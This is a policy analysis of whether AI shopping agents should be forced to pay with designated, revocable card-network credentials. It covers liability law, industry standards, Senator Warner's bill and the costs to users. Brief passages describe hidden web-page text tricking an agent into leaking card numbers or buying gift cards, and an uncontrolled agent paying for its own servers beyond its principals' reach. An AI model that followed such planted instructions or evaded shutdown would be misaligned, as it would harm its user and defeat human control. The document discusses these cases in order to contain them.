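If Visa can't punish an unregistered provider, the case for private rules depends on whether the card networks can make registration worthwhile. They can offer users more protection, change who pays for disputes, get more payments approved, and threaten registered firms with fines or exclusion. These incentives differ in strength and affect different people.

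Protection appeals mainly to users. Reshmi Suresh, who heads agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that American Express launched Amex Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026, a commitment to back card members' purchases by registered agents. Worldpay's own survey suggests that such promises matter, since 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase and 50% said that fraud protections would make them trust the agent more. In Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), a survey published by its merchant services arm, fewer than four in ten consumers would give an agent access to their saved payment credentials.

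Visa's promises to cardholders are less clear. TinyFish quotes a clause that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Evidora (2026), another vendor, claims Visa has confirmed that its zero-liability guarantee covers purchases by agents. Both could be right if the guarantee applies when a thief takes over the agent and the clause applies when the agent misreads its instructions. But users who have to work this out themselves have less reason to prefer the token.

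The rules on disputes appeal more to shops. When a cardholder disputes a payment, her bank can take the money back from the shop through a chargeback. Suresh writes that if an agent authenticates properly and has a valid token, the issuer generally bears the loss from fraud, as it does with other authenticated tokens. If the buyer only types in a card number, without authentication, the shop often bears the loss. A shop therefore has reason to prefer agents with designated credentials, particularly since, as Goodwin warns, a high chargeback rate can lead to penalties or the loss of its payment processor.

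This incentive is weakest for the disputes agents are most likely to cause. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within the user's stated limits but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. No thief was involved, and the user had authorised the agent to buy a ticket. Suresh says that the networks have no clear answer about who should bear such a loss, and that "No liability shift exists yet" for agents. According to TinyFish, neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guides have a code for an agent's mistake. A shop that accepts only registered agents would therefore gain some protection against thieves but little against disappointed customers. Even American Express's promise covers the card member and doesn't specify what the shop loses.

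Approval rates may be a stronger incentive, because a provider can't sell an agent that fails to complete purchases. Many online shops use EMV 3-D Secure, a system that lets the buyer's bank check who is paying. The bank's software examines up to 150 pieces of data about the device, the internet connection and the buyer's behaviour. If everything looks normal, the payment goes through without interruption. An agent running in a data centre connects from a server's address and doesn't type like a human, so the bank asks for further proof, such as a code sent by text message or a fingerprint. The agent can't provide it, and the payment times out, according to FBT Gibbons.

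A passkey reduces this problem because the user proves her identity when she gives the instruction. Visa reports that passkeys secured every completed transaction in its Agentic Ready programme, where banks test agents' payments. Agents without such an arrangement may already be losing sales. An article in the trade magazine The Green Sheet claims that older fraud systems block legitimate purchases by agents. The dispute company Chargebacks911 also expects systems built around human behaviour to produce more false alarms, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*.

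However, an agent that works in the user's own browser avoids much of this trouble. The bank sees the user's usual computer and internet address, and the user can type in any code it sends. For the provider of such an agent, registration might bring few extra approvals, and it would add a passkey and an enrolment process that some users would abandon.

Fines and exclusion, by contrast, matter most to firms that have already joined. Visa's 2024 rulebook includes "Non-Compliance Assessments", which are charges for breaking the rules. Goodwin expects that firms that follow the new rules will probably avoid these fines, although users can still sue a provider whose agent exceeded its instructions. Exclusion would hurt more, because removal from Visa's registry affects all of a provider's customers at once.

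Visa also decides which agents to approve. When it launched its protocol for recognising agents, it said approved agents met its standards for trust and reliability but did not detail the criteria, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. That discretion lets Visa act quickly against a bad provider, but it also lets Visa exclude a good one, which raises questions of market power.

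A provider that has never registered has no approval to lose, but shops could still turn its agents away. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that merchants will accept payments from trusted agents but keep blocking unverified automation. The pressure this puts on a provider depends on whether shops can recognise its agents.

### How quickly private rules can spread

Networks can change their rules without waiting for a legislature. They make most changes in two release periods each year, in spring and autumn, and some changes force merchants to adopt new services, according to PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026). *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), a list of upcoming changes from the card processor Marqeta, includes two examples from one release. From 10 November 2026, Mastercard required issuers to receive new data showing the third parties involved in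 token payments. From late October, Visa required banks in Canada, Latin America and several other regions to support an indicator for its online authentication programme.

Neither entry mentions AI agents, but a network could use the same process to make every issuer read an agent's mark. That would achieve part of what a legal duty on issuers would, and in many countries at once.

The networks can also reach many users through a few companies. EMARKETER's *Visa’s agentic commerce hub positions the network as an agentic middle man* reports that Mastercard has arranged for Agent Pay to support purchases in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and both networks have partnerships with OpenAI. In April, Visa (2026) introduced Intelligent Commerce Connect, which gives smaller firms a single connection that works with several networks and agent protocols. It began as a pilot with partners including Amazon's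 cloud business, AWS.

Banks have joined these trials quickly. Visa started Agentic Ready in Europe and extended it to two more regions at the end of April 2026. Visa (2026) announced more than 50 partners in Asia Pacific and reported that dozens of issuers were testing payments in Latin America and the Caribbean. TinyFish reports that by July more than 30 European issuers, including Barclays, ING and Revolut, were taking part in live purchases, but only four merchants were selling: lastminute.com, Frasers, Cleverbridge and BrickDepot. Visa's November programme was for acquirers and merchants, which had been slower to join.

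These figures count participants, not payments. A bank that has approved one test purchase counts as much as a bank that handles thousands, so the figures show that the system works and that banks are interested, but not how many agents use it. Mastercard's chief executive said in 2026 that volumes were not yet significant. Visa says fully autonomous purchasing is in its "early days" and that a person is still involved in the vast majority of deployments. If that person sees the seller and the amount before approving, many of these purchases wouldn't count as agents' payments under the definition suggested for a statute.

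More than half of Visa's global e-commerce volume already uses tokens, and the company aims for 100%, according to Visa's *From bot to buyer*. That share includes all kinds of tokens, such as those in phone wallets and those that shops keep for returning customers. It shows that Visa can move a very large share of online payments away from card numbers without a law requiring it. It doesn't measure the share of agents' purchases that carry an agent's mark, which nobody can calculate without knowing how much undeclared agents spend.

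### What the industry is standardising first

Visa's and Mastercard's tokens each work within one company's system. EMVCo, the technical body behind the specifications for chip cards and 3-D Secure, sets common standards for cards. On 1 September 2026, EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework for payments by agents and invited comments until the end of the month. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on the subject, warned in an article published by EMVCo that the many competing standards and protocols could fragment the market.

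The draft focuses on recording what the user wanted. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer in which firms can register a user's instruction, look it up and update it before, during and after a payment. This is most useful when an instruction stays in effect for some time. Suppose a user lets her agent spend up to $200 a month on pet food at any shop. Each shop sees only its own sales, so none can tell whether the next purchase would exceed her budget. A shared record could hold the limit and the running total.

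EMVCo says it "may consider" know-your-agent capabilities and "Agentic Transaction Indicators", which would signal that an agent took part in a payment, for future publications. Leaving these for later is sensible for settling disputes, because the parties usually disagree about what the user asked for. In case A, the record could show that a faulty agent had exceeded its instructions. But it is the wrong order for an emergency halt, because a detailed record of the user's instructions won't help a bank find agent payments that aren't marked as such.

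Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are also collaborating on a know-your-agent framework. If the companies accept one another's checks, a provider could be vetted once instead of three times. The collaboration would also help contain a dangerous agent if each company told the others when it removed a provider. Otherwise, a provider that lost its Visa tokens could keep using Mastercard's.

### Agents and dangers the rules don't reach

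The main objection to relying on card networks is that their rules can bind only participating firms and are designed to keep payments moving and disputes rare, rather than to contain a dangerous AI system.

Agents can also pay with stablecoins, which are outside the card networks' reach. With Coinbase's x402 protocol, a website can request payment from an agent, and the agent can send stablecoins immediately without a person's involvement. FBT Gibbons writes that none of the card networks' rules then apply, including those on authentication and chargebacks. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but they typically wait for a request from a court or another public authority.

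Defenders of private rules can answer that a statute has gaps as well. An American law would have trouble reaching a provider abroad, whereas Visa can require any provider that wants its tokens to register, wherever the provider is based. An agent can pay with stablecoins only if the seller accepts them. Neither a statute nor a network rule can make the agent in case C register.

The networks' motives are a more serious problem. The man in case B, who has his agent rent servers for a fraud, may never cause a dispute, because he pays the hosting company on time and has no reason to ask for his money back. His victims lose money in other payments, which may have no visible connection to the agent. Suresh proposes that merchants score agents by measures such as order size, return rate and chargeback rate to learn which are good for business. This man's agent would probably score well. Visa (2026)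 has announced its own agent scoring, and a score based on similar measures would have the same weakness.

Emergency powers under the existing rules also focus on fraud. Visa doesn't normally let an issuer block all payments from a particular place or type of merchant. Exceptions apply when local regulations require a block, or when Visa has allowed temporary refusals because of an immediate fraud threat. So the network can already permit broad refusals at short notice. But an agent paying for its own servers with valid credentials might not look like a fraud threat, even if the authorities urgently wanted to stop it.

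One reply is that revocation works whatever Visa's reasons for building it. A registry designed to reduce disputes can also cut off a provider whose agents have become dangerous. Visa lacks a motive to use it this way, but a government can give it one. Visa already refuses payments in some countries because American sanctions law requires it to. A legislature could similarly give the authorities the power to order Visa and Mastercard to suspend a provider's tokens in an emergency. It would not have to require every agent to have a token, and could leave designation to the networks.

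This answers the objection about motives, but the order would stop only the agents that had joined voluntarily, and the published figures don't show how many have. The incentives also work best on companies that would probably obey a statute anyway. A statute could add providers that would follow a law but see too little benefit in the networks' terms. The most likely example is a company whose agent shops through the user's own browser and already gets most of its payments approved.

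## The case for ordinary cards and accounts, and what a requirement would cost users

Card network rules are hard to apply to an agent that shops in its user's own browser and pays with her own card. A full mandate would forbid this kind of shopping, but some economists and software developers think the law should protect it. They point out that people already buy things through others, and that the account holder remains responsible no matter who makes the purchase. They could also argue that a rule about payment credentials would mostly burden people who obey it, because a dangerous agent would ignore it.

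### Buying through someone else

People already let others make purchases for them. A parent reads a card number over the phone to a son who is ordering the family's groceries, a manager lends an assistant the company card, and a traveller gives a travel agent some dates, a budget and a way to pay. Banks will often issue an extra card for a regular helper, but no American law requires anyone to ask for one.

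The law of agency determines who is responsible when one person acts for another. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), a law journal article, explains that it applies when both people consent to the arrangement and the one being acted for, the principal, keeps the right to control what the other does. For example, a manager who sends an assistant to buy printer paper owes the shop for the paper. On this view, an AI agent is another kind of helper, and a user who gives it her card likewise owes the shop for what it buys.

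The comparison is imperfect because software is not a legal person. A manager can sue an assistant who spends the money on himself, but nobody can sue an AI agent. People who favour letting agents use ordinary cards can reply that this makes responsibility simpler, because the user can't shift the blame to the agent and has to pay. She may then have a claim against the company that provided the agent.

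Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, sees some logic in comparing an agent to a personal shopper but raises another difference: a human shopper works slowly, whereas many copies of an agent can run in parallel, and shops built their systems for human speed. This matters most in case A, where a registered provider's agents malfunction. A human assistant who misreads a shopping list gets the wrong groceries for one household, but a faulty update could make a million users' agents place every order twice. Each user is answerable for her own card, but none of them can stop the other agents.

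The objection that only law-abiding people would comply is strongest in case B, with the fraudster, and case C, with the uncontrolled agent, though how many such agents could evade a requirement depends on what else they could pay with. The objection fails in case A because the provider would comply. In that case, defenders of ordinary cards have to argue that the provider can stop its own agents without the banks' help. It usually can if the agents run on its computers, but less often if users have installed them on their own computers.

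### How US law treats a payment by an agent

A law-firm briefing published by Mondaq describes the division of liability between a user and her bank as largely settled. If she gives her credentials to another person or an AI agent, she is responsible for the resulting transactions unless she has told the bank that the permission has ended or the bank has breached its own security procedures. The details depend on how the agent pays.

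| Payment | US rules | If the agent exceeds its instructions | What the payer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card or transfer from a consumer's bank account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | The law presumes that the consumer authorised the payment | Tell the bank that the agent may no longer pay |
| Consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | The payment arguably still counts as authorised | Dispute goods that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed |
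| Company payment order or any wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted | The customer generally has to pay if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith | Argue that the procedure was unreasonable or that the bank didn't follow it |

Suppose the shoe buyer gives her agent her debit card and a limit of $150, and it buys a $900 pair of boots. Her bank probably owes her nothing. But if a thief had stolen the card and bought the boots, she could have lost at most $50, as long as she told the bank within two business days of noticing the theft.

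A credit card gives her slightly more protection. Her liability for unauthorised use is again at most $50, but a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority if an outsider would reasonably infer it from her conduct, and giving the agent her card number arguably meets that test. She can still dispute goods the shop failed to deliver as agreed. But if the shop sends exactly the boots the agent ordered, her real complaint is about the agent. According to the briefing, some disappointed customers are likely to describe the problem as one of delivery or acceptance anyway, and the shop then bears the loss in practice.

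When an attacker tricks an agent, a user's protection can depend on how the money is taken, even if she loses the same amount. If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into sending her card number to a criminal, who then uses it, she is probably protected because she never gave the criminal her card. If the text instead tricks the agent into buying gift cards and sending him the codes, her claim is much weaker because the agent itself made the payment.

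Her right to end the agent's permission is also less useful with an ordinary card. She can tell her bank that the agent may no longer pay, and she should then not be responsible for its later payments. But the bank would have to replace the card to stop those payments.

The law is least settled on disputes between the user and the agent provider. According to the briefing, courts would have to decide case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The user might sue the provider for breach of contract, but if she runs an open-source agent on her own computer, she is her own provider and has nobody to sue.

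These rules support the claim that the account holder stays responsible. They also show that a mandate alone wouldn't get the shoe buyer her money back. Her protection under Regulation E depends on whether she gave the agent access to her account, which she does with either a token or a card number. To protect her against an agent's mistakes, legislators would have to change the refund rules as well.

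### Fradkin and Imas's case for a right to use agents

The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas argued in January 2026 that users should have a right to send an AI agent to any platform they can use themselves. According to Rinehart's summary of their essay, the agent would have to work through the user's own browser and credentials, act only at the user's direction, identify itself as an AI agent for a specific user, and collect no more data than the purchase needs.

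PPC Land's *Why your AI agent can't book flights yet* describes an agent trying to book a flight in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The agent struggled with pages designed for people, took much longer than a person would, and made errors. According to the article, companies are likely to fix such technical problems, and the law is the harder obstacle. Many websites forbid "robots" in their terms of service. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a federal appeals court held that a company that keeps accessing a site after the owner has explicitly refused permission can violate the federal law against computer fraud. A platform can therefore ban outside agents and offer only its own. Amazon has already sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

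Fradkin and Imas call a platform's own agent a "bowling-shoe agent", after the shoes customers have to rent at a bowling alley. They doubt that such an agent would serve the shopper well, because many platforms earn money by showing sponsored products. An independent agent could compare thousands of offers across several sites and ignore the sponsored ones. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak, Fradkin and colleagues expect agents to dramatically reduce transaction costs, meaning the effort of searching, comparing and negotiating.

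Fradkin and Imas's proposal doesn't fully match any of the three views on designation. The agent pays with an ordinary card and tells the shop that it is an agent, but the bank doesn't know. When a Visa token is typed into a guest checkout form, the bank can know that an agent is buying, while the shop may not. Under Fradkin and Imas's rule, a shop could turn away a misbehaving agent, but a bank still couldn't block an agent's payments without also blocking the user's own.

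They accept that hidden instructions and phishing could trick an agent that enters payment details by itself. They propose setting security standards for agents and perhaps letting platforms certify particular ones as safe, without allowing a general ban. Somebody would still have to decide which agents are good enough, so they and supporters of a mandate both face the problem of keeping that decision fair.

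Rinehart objects that their right would force platforms to accept agents against their own contracts and to rebuild their systems before anyone has settled the standards. He also thinks it is too early to know whether "reasonable security requirements" would work. But he warns against officially approving any one protocol, because nobody knows which will be most reliable. That warning applies equally to a statute that named the card networks' tokens.

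### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has put part of this idea into a draft bill, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. It would let users of large online platforms appoint an outside agent to shop and manage their accounts there. The platforms would have to offer agents an interface on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The discussion draft, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines a large platform as one that had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

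The draft also puts duties on the agent. It must keep the user's data safe, follow her directions, meet her reasonable expectations, and act with the care of a prudent person. It must keep real-time records and show them to her on request. It must not pass its authority to another agent without her specific permission. No contract or terms of service can waive these duties.

Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents could use the interface, and the FTC could remove those that broke the rules. A platform could also refuse an agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud. But the draft contains no rule on which card or account an agent must use, so agents could pay the largest shops with ordinary ones.

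Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill covers agents that enter through a separate interface but doesn't address those that control a user's browser and act as the user, the arrangement Fradkin and Imas most want to protect. The bill also leaves open who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that regulators could enforce the duty of loyalty because nobody yet knows how to prove that an agent stayed faithful to its user, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents to Amazon and Google*. She adds that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which upheld the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies, left the FTC less independent than the bill seems to assume. A designation law that gave the FTC control over who may run an agent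 would have the same weakness.

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a senator will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but that it is unclear what shape Congress's work on AI will take. The new majorities may improve the bill's chances.

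### Which costs come from a mandate

Agents already have trouble completing purchases. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) reports that Matt Maher, who runs the research firm M7 Innovations, blamed security checks, a lack of standards and retailers that block outside agents. None of these problems comes from a law requiring designated credentials. Under such a law, users would lose whatever benefits they get from letting agents use ordinary cards. There is little data on the size of that loss because no country has tried such a requirement.

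### Small and open-source developers

A developer called paquino11 built an agent from Browser Use, an open-source tool, and a Google model that was free at the time. PPC Land reports that the agent opened Google Flights and searched for trips between Gothenburg and London. Anyone could copy the published code and run a similar agent on a home computer.

Under a mandate, none of these people could let the agent pay unless someone registered it, and many hobbyists lack the business details that Visa asks for. A start-up has those details but would have to wait for Visa's approval. This would burden the developers and the users who prefer their software to a large company's. Most of the burden would come from the mandate, because today such an agent can pay with its owner's card at any shop that doesn't block it.

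Supporters could let an intermediary register many small developers together, as Visa already does. They could also copy Warner's draft, which treats a person who runs an agent only for himself as a provider and allows the FTC to accept registration by self-attestation. But if anyone can register by filling in a form, being on the register is weak evidence of who they are. The FTC or a certification body would have up to 180 days to evaluate each registration, and if a malicious provider could start work immediately, it could do a lot of damage in that time.

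A better solution for hobbyists might leave the register out. A hobbyist's bank has already checked his identity, so it could give him a marked credential for his agent without asking who wrote the software. The bank could trace the agent's payments to him and stop them without stopping his other payments. It still couldn't identify everyone running the same faulty program, so a fault in popular open-source code would require action at many banks. That drawback seems acceptable for the sake of letting people run their own agents.

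### Disabled people who shop through software

Practical Ecommerce reports that developers of shopping agents compare them to a browser or an accessibility aid, and argue that a marketplace blocks human shoppers when it admits only a few AI partners. For some people, an agent does work much like an accessibility aid. A blind shopper may find it much easier to ask an agent for a kettle under $40 than to work through a page of unlabelled buttons, and someone with a severe tremor may be unable to fill in a checkout form. There are no reliable counts of disabled people who shop this way.

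Badly designed websites cause much of the difficulty these shoppers face, with or without a mandate. A mandate would add an enrolment process. Users may have to read a code from a text message within a time limit, then confirm each instruction with a passkey, which often means giving a fingerprint or looking at a camera. The mandate could also remove specialised tools if their developers are too small to register.

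Supporters can reduce the burden by requiring banks to offer accessible ways to enrol, including by phone or in a branch, and by letting a carer help without taking over the account. If the law treats a payment as the person's own, rather than an agent's, once she has seen the seller and the amount, "seen" has to include hearing them read aloud. The law would then not cover ordinary screen readers, which read a page aloud without choosing anything.

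A general exemption for assistive software would be harder to defend. Any provider could describe its agent as an accessibility aid, and a bank could not check the claim without asking customers about their health. Making the designated credential usable by everyone would be safer than asking disabled people to prove they need an exception.

### People without a card that supports tokens

Visa's programme requires an eligible card and the issuer's approval for an agent's token, so it excludes customers of banks that haven't joined, holders of some prepaid cards, and anyone without a card. In a 2023 survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, 4.2% of American households, about 5.6 million, had no bank account. Some of them shop online with prepaid cards.

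A mandate would hurt people whose cards work at checkout but don't qualify for an agent's token. People with no card would lose little, because they can't easily pay online now. Suppose a man keeps his money on a small issuer's prepaid card that doesn't qualify. His agent can buy bus tickets with it today, but under a mandate he would have to buy them himself or open an account elsewhere, even though he has done nothing wrong and the sums are small. Far more people could be in his position in countries where shoppers often pay by bank transfer.

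To prevent this, legislators could require every issuer to offer designated credentials before the ban on ordinary instruments takes effect. They could also accept credentials for bank transfers. Both measures would move the cost to banks, and small banks have already resisted building large-bank systems for limited uses. An exemption for low-value payments would help the man with the bus tickets without costing his bank anything, but it would also let through agents that use small payments to do harm.

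### Records of what people buy

A card payment already creates a record of the shop and the amount. A designated credential adds the agent's identity and the user's instruction, including a description of the goods, so Visa may learn that a user wants black running shoes in size 10.5. This hardly matters for shoes, but the description could also mention a pregnancy test, a book about leaving a violent partner or a donation to a political cause.

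Some of this loss of privacy comes with any commercial agent, because the provider has to read the request to carry it out. The mandate also puts a copy of the request at the payment network and leaves users no lawful way to avoid this. Without the mandate, a user who cares about privacy could run an agent on her own computer and pay with an ordinary card, and the network would see no more than it does when she shops herself.

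Under Warner's draft, an agent could not collect, use or share a user's data beyond what its service requires, or keep it for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale. The user could also direct the agent to delete records. But these duties apply only to agents and their providers, so a law requiring designated credentials would need similar limits for card networks and banks.

A law could also keep the description away from the network. Visa doesn't need to know about the shoes to compare the merchant and the amount when the agent pays. The provider could store the description and send Visa only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from both the description and a secret random number. In a dispute, the provider would reveal the description and the number, and anyone could recompute the code to check that nobody had changed the description. The user would keep most of her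 privacy, and the parties would still have their evidence.

This would not satisfy everyone who wants a mandate, because an authority searching for agents that buy chemicals or computing power would want to read the descriptions. The more authorities use a designation law to monitor agents rather than to stop them, the more they also monitor the people those agents work for.

### Fees and the power to admit agents

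A fixed cost is hardest for small providers to bear. Suppose registration, security audits and legal advice cost $20,000 a year. A provider with a million users would pay two cents per user, while one with 500 users would pay $40 per user. The real figure is unknown, and Visa or Mastercard could change it at any time.

Shops' costs would also rise if the law pushed agents from bank transfers to cards, because accepting a card usually costs a shop more than accepting a transfer. Shops recover much of this cost through higher prices, so customers who never use an agent would bear part of it.

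The card networks' power to refuse an agent may matter more than the fee. At present, a provider that Visa turns down can still let users pay with ordinary cards. Under a mandate that recognised only card network tokens, it would have to persuade Mastercard or close its shopping service. Visa already has great influence over payments. In a September 2024 lawsuit, the US Justice Department alleged that it handled more than 60% of American debit transactions and charged over $7 billion a year in fees on them. Visa and Mastercard also have partnerships with OpenAI, whose smaller rivals would need approval from at least one of the two networks under such a mandate.

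Even without a mandate, online platforms already restrict AI agents. According to Rinehart, Amazon has repeatedly changed its site's instructions for automated visitors to keep agents out, eBay's user agreement bans "buy-for-me agents", and Shopify requires a human review step. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) describes how companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta already stand between people and what they want online, and profit by collecting personal data or selling attention. Agents loyal to their users could shift some of this power back to them, according to an argument published in Lawfare. People who hope for that shift will not want a card network to choose which agents may shop.

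However, a mandate could also limit the networks' power, as the Warner draft would do for platforms. A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to give its reasons and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal to the FTC. Fees would have to be proportional to the platform's cost and risk, and no certification body could depend on a single provider or platform for most of its revenue. Legislators could impose the same terms on Visa and Mastercard, and let banks and others compete with them by issuing qualifying credentials.

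These protections would slow the removal of a dangerous provider if it could keep its tokens during an appeal. Warner's draft avoids the problem by letting a platform keep an agent out while the provider fixes the fault. A designation law could similarly let the network suspend a provider first and hear its appeal quickly afterwards. Small providers would still carry most of the risk of a mistaken suspension, since a few weeks without payments could ruin them.

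### Business purchasing systems

A manufacturer's software might use a language model to choose among suppliers of cardboard boxes and then pay by bank transfer. The definition suggested for a statute would treat these as an agent's payments unless an employee approved each one. The company would have to pay by card, find a bank that offers marked transfers or have an employee approve each payment. On a $40,000 invoice, a 2% card fee would cost the supplier $800, which it would probably try to recover from the company.

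Companies and their software suppliers would bear this cost, most of which would come from the mandate. Some companies will replace their purchasing software in the next few years anyway, so a new payment method would add less to their costs.

The public gains least from designation when a company pays its suppliers. A company and its bank can already agree on a security procedure, and Article 4A generally holds the company to payments that pass it. The bank also knows which company is paying, and the supplier usually knows its customer. Supporters of a requirement could therefore exempt payments from a company's own account to suppliers that an employee has approved in advance. A faulty agent could still order too much, but it couldn't send the money to anyone the employee hadn't approved.

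To pay new suppliers, the company could open a separate bank account with a limited balance for the agent. If the bank marked the account as an agent's and could freeze it separately, the account would serve as a designated credential. The company would need to change its bank details in the software, which is much cheaper than replacing the software.

### What users would get in return

Supporters of a mandate can answer that designated credentials benefit the people who would have to use them. In the boots example, the token should prevent the loss. If the buyer's instruction has a $150 limit, Visa should decline the $900 payment, and she won't have to argue with her bank about Regulation E. Preventing the loss is probably the most valuable benefit, because US law gives her so little help after the money is gone.

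She could get some of this protection in other ways. A one-time virtual card number can have a spending limit, and a separate account with $150 in it can't pay for $900 boots unless the bank allows an overdraft. Neither checks whether the agent chose the right shop, but both are simple and don't require the agent provider to register.

A recorded instruction would also make disputes clearer, though not always in her favour. If she asked for one pair of shoes for up to $150 and the agent bought two, she could use the record as evidence against the provider. But if she approved a broad instruction with a limit of $10,000 and no named merchant, the record would make it harder for her to claim she never agreed to the purchase.

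The bank can also stop the agent without disabling her card. With an ordinary card, she would have to wait for a replacement and then update every subscription that uses the old number. Someone with only one card could go several days without an easy way to buy food or fuel.

These are good reasons to offer designated credentials and tell people about them. They don't by themselves justify forbidding agents to use ordinary cards and accounts, because a user who understands the risk can decide whether the protection is worth the trouble. Supporters of a requirement could respond that many users won't understand the risk. Few people know that their bank may refuse a refund when their own agent overspends, and a warning on a screen is easy to dismiss. But legislators could address this by making designated credentials the default and letting users switch to an ordinary card after a clear explanation.

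A requirement is easier to justify as protection for other people than as protection for the user. When an agent works properly, a user who gives it her card number mostly risks her own money. But if many agents malfunction at once, a bank that can't tell their payments from other payments may refuse payments from many people who have never used an agent.

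## Which harmful agents would lose the ability to pay

Even if banks could halt only the payments marked as coming from agents, an agent that has lost its designated credential might still pay with its user's own card, a virtual card, a prepaid or gift card, a bank transfer, a newly opened account or a stablecoin wallet. Different firms control these routes, and most of those firms would not know that an agent was paying.

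### Six other ways to pay

| Route | Who holds identity records | Who can block it, and how fast | Would they know an agent is paying? | What a mandate would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own card | The issuer | The issuer, from the next payment | Rarely | Providers would have to keep card numbers away from their agents |
| Virtual card | The firm that issued it | That firm, from the next payment | Yes, if it issued the card for an agent | A mark that banks and networks can read |
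| Prepaid or gift card | The issuer if the holder registered the card, otherwise perhaps nobody | The issuer, once it has the card number | Rarely | Little |
| Bank transfer | The payer's bank | The payer's bank, before the next transfer | Sometimes, from the login | A lawful, marked form of transfer |
| Newly opened account | The bank that opened it, but the records may be false | That bank, once it links the account to the agent | Not if the applicant appears to be a person | Little |
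| Stablecoin wallet | The wallet company or exchange, if the owner used one | A wallet company at once; the coin's issuer usually after an official request | Only if someone set up the wallet for an agent | A mark on wallets that companies run |

**The user's own card.** Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that JPMorgan Chase, the largest US credit card issuer by purchase volume, has been blocking agents when customers give them card details. Executives at other large banks think agents are difficult or even impossible to spot. Michael Spelfogel, president of the card technology company Cardless, believes banks can slow agents' spending "for a year or two" but can't stop it. His company is working on payments by agents, so he has an interest in that prediction.

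A mandate would not help the bank see more. It would only make law-abiding providers keep card numbers away from their agents.

Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* (2026), a guide from a company that sells payment cards to businesses, describes cards with a spending cap, a list of permitted merchant types, an expiry date and a limit on the number of payments in a given time. A business can cancel one of these cards without affecting its others. In the guide, the agent requests its own card from the issuer's software, so stopping the agent requires withdrawing its permission to request new cards as well as cancelling the one it holds.

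The payment company Stripe handles some purchases through its Link wallet differently, creating a one-time card for the exact price and then charging the user's real card, according to Mint. There is no lasting credential to revoke, so Stripe would stop the agent by refusing to create the next card. Stripe knows that an agent is buying, but the bank behind the real card may not. Under a mandate, Stripe would have to mark the one-time cards so that banks and networks could recognise them. This should be a fairly small change, because Stripe already knows which cards are for agents. It would help in case A, in which a registered provider's agents malfunction, because a network could then stop them whichever firm had issued their cards.

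**Prepaid and gift cards.** A reloadable prepaid card usually requires an identity check, but a gift card from a supermarket often doesn't. The issuer can cancel either kind if it has the card number, but it has no reason to until somebody reports the card. It also can't tell whether a person or an agent is spending the balance. Banning agents from using these cards would make the payments illegal but no easier to detect. Limiting the value of cards sold without an identity check would probably be more effective.

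If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into buying gift cards, cancelling the agent's token afterwards doesn't recover the money. The gift card company would have to cancel each card before someone spent it. Issuers could reduce this risk by blocking an agent's credential from buying gift cards unless the user asks for them.

**Bank transfers.** Several large US banks restrict agents' access to customer accounts. JPMorgan Chase does not let outside agents log in with a customer's password, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Agents can read balances and some other data through an approved connection, but they can't send money or pay bills, and the bank has set no date for changing this. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Citi has a similar policy, and Bank of America is working with AI companies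 to ensure that a person authorises any money leaving an account.

A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' credentials, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. That seems to contradict the bankers who see little hope of spotting agents that use cards. One likely explanation is that banks can observe visits to their own websites, whereas card payments start on a shop's website. Even so, IBTimes UK warns that banks may struggle to tell an agent from the account holder when both use the same password.

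TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* reports that banks are also preparing to shut down customer accounts quickly in an emergency and restore them afterwards. A shutdown would stop both agents and people from using the accounts. A mandate could add a type of transfer marked as coming from an agent, which banks could halt without stopping people's payments. Outside emergencies, these transfers would give agents more ways to pay than JPMorgan's customers can give them now.

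For newly opened accounts, as with renting servers, the identity check matters much more than designation, because the application wouldn't mention an agent. If someone opens the account with false or stolen details, the bank can still freeze it, but the records will lead to the wrong person.

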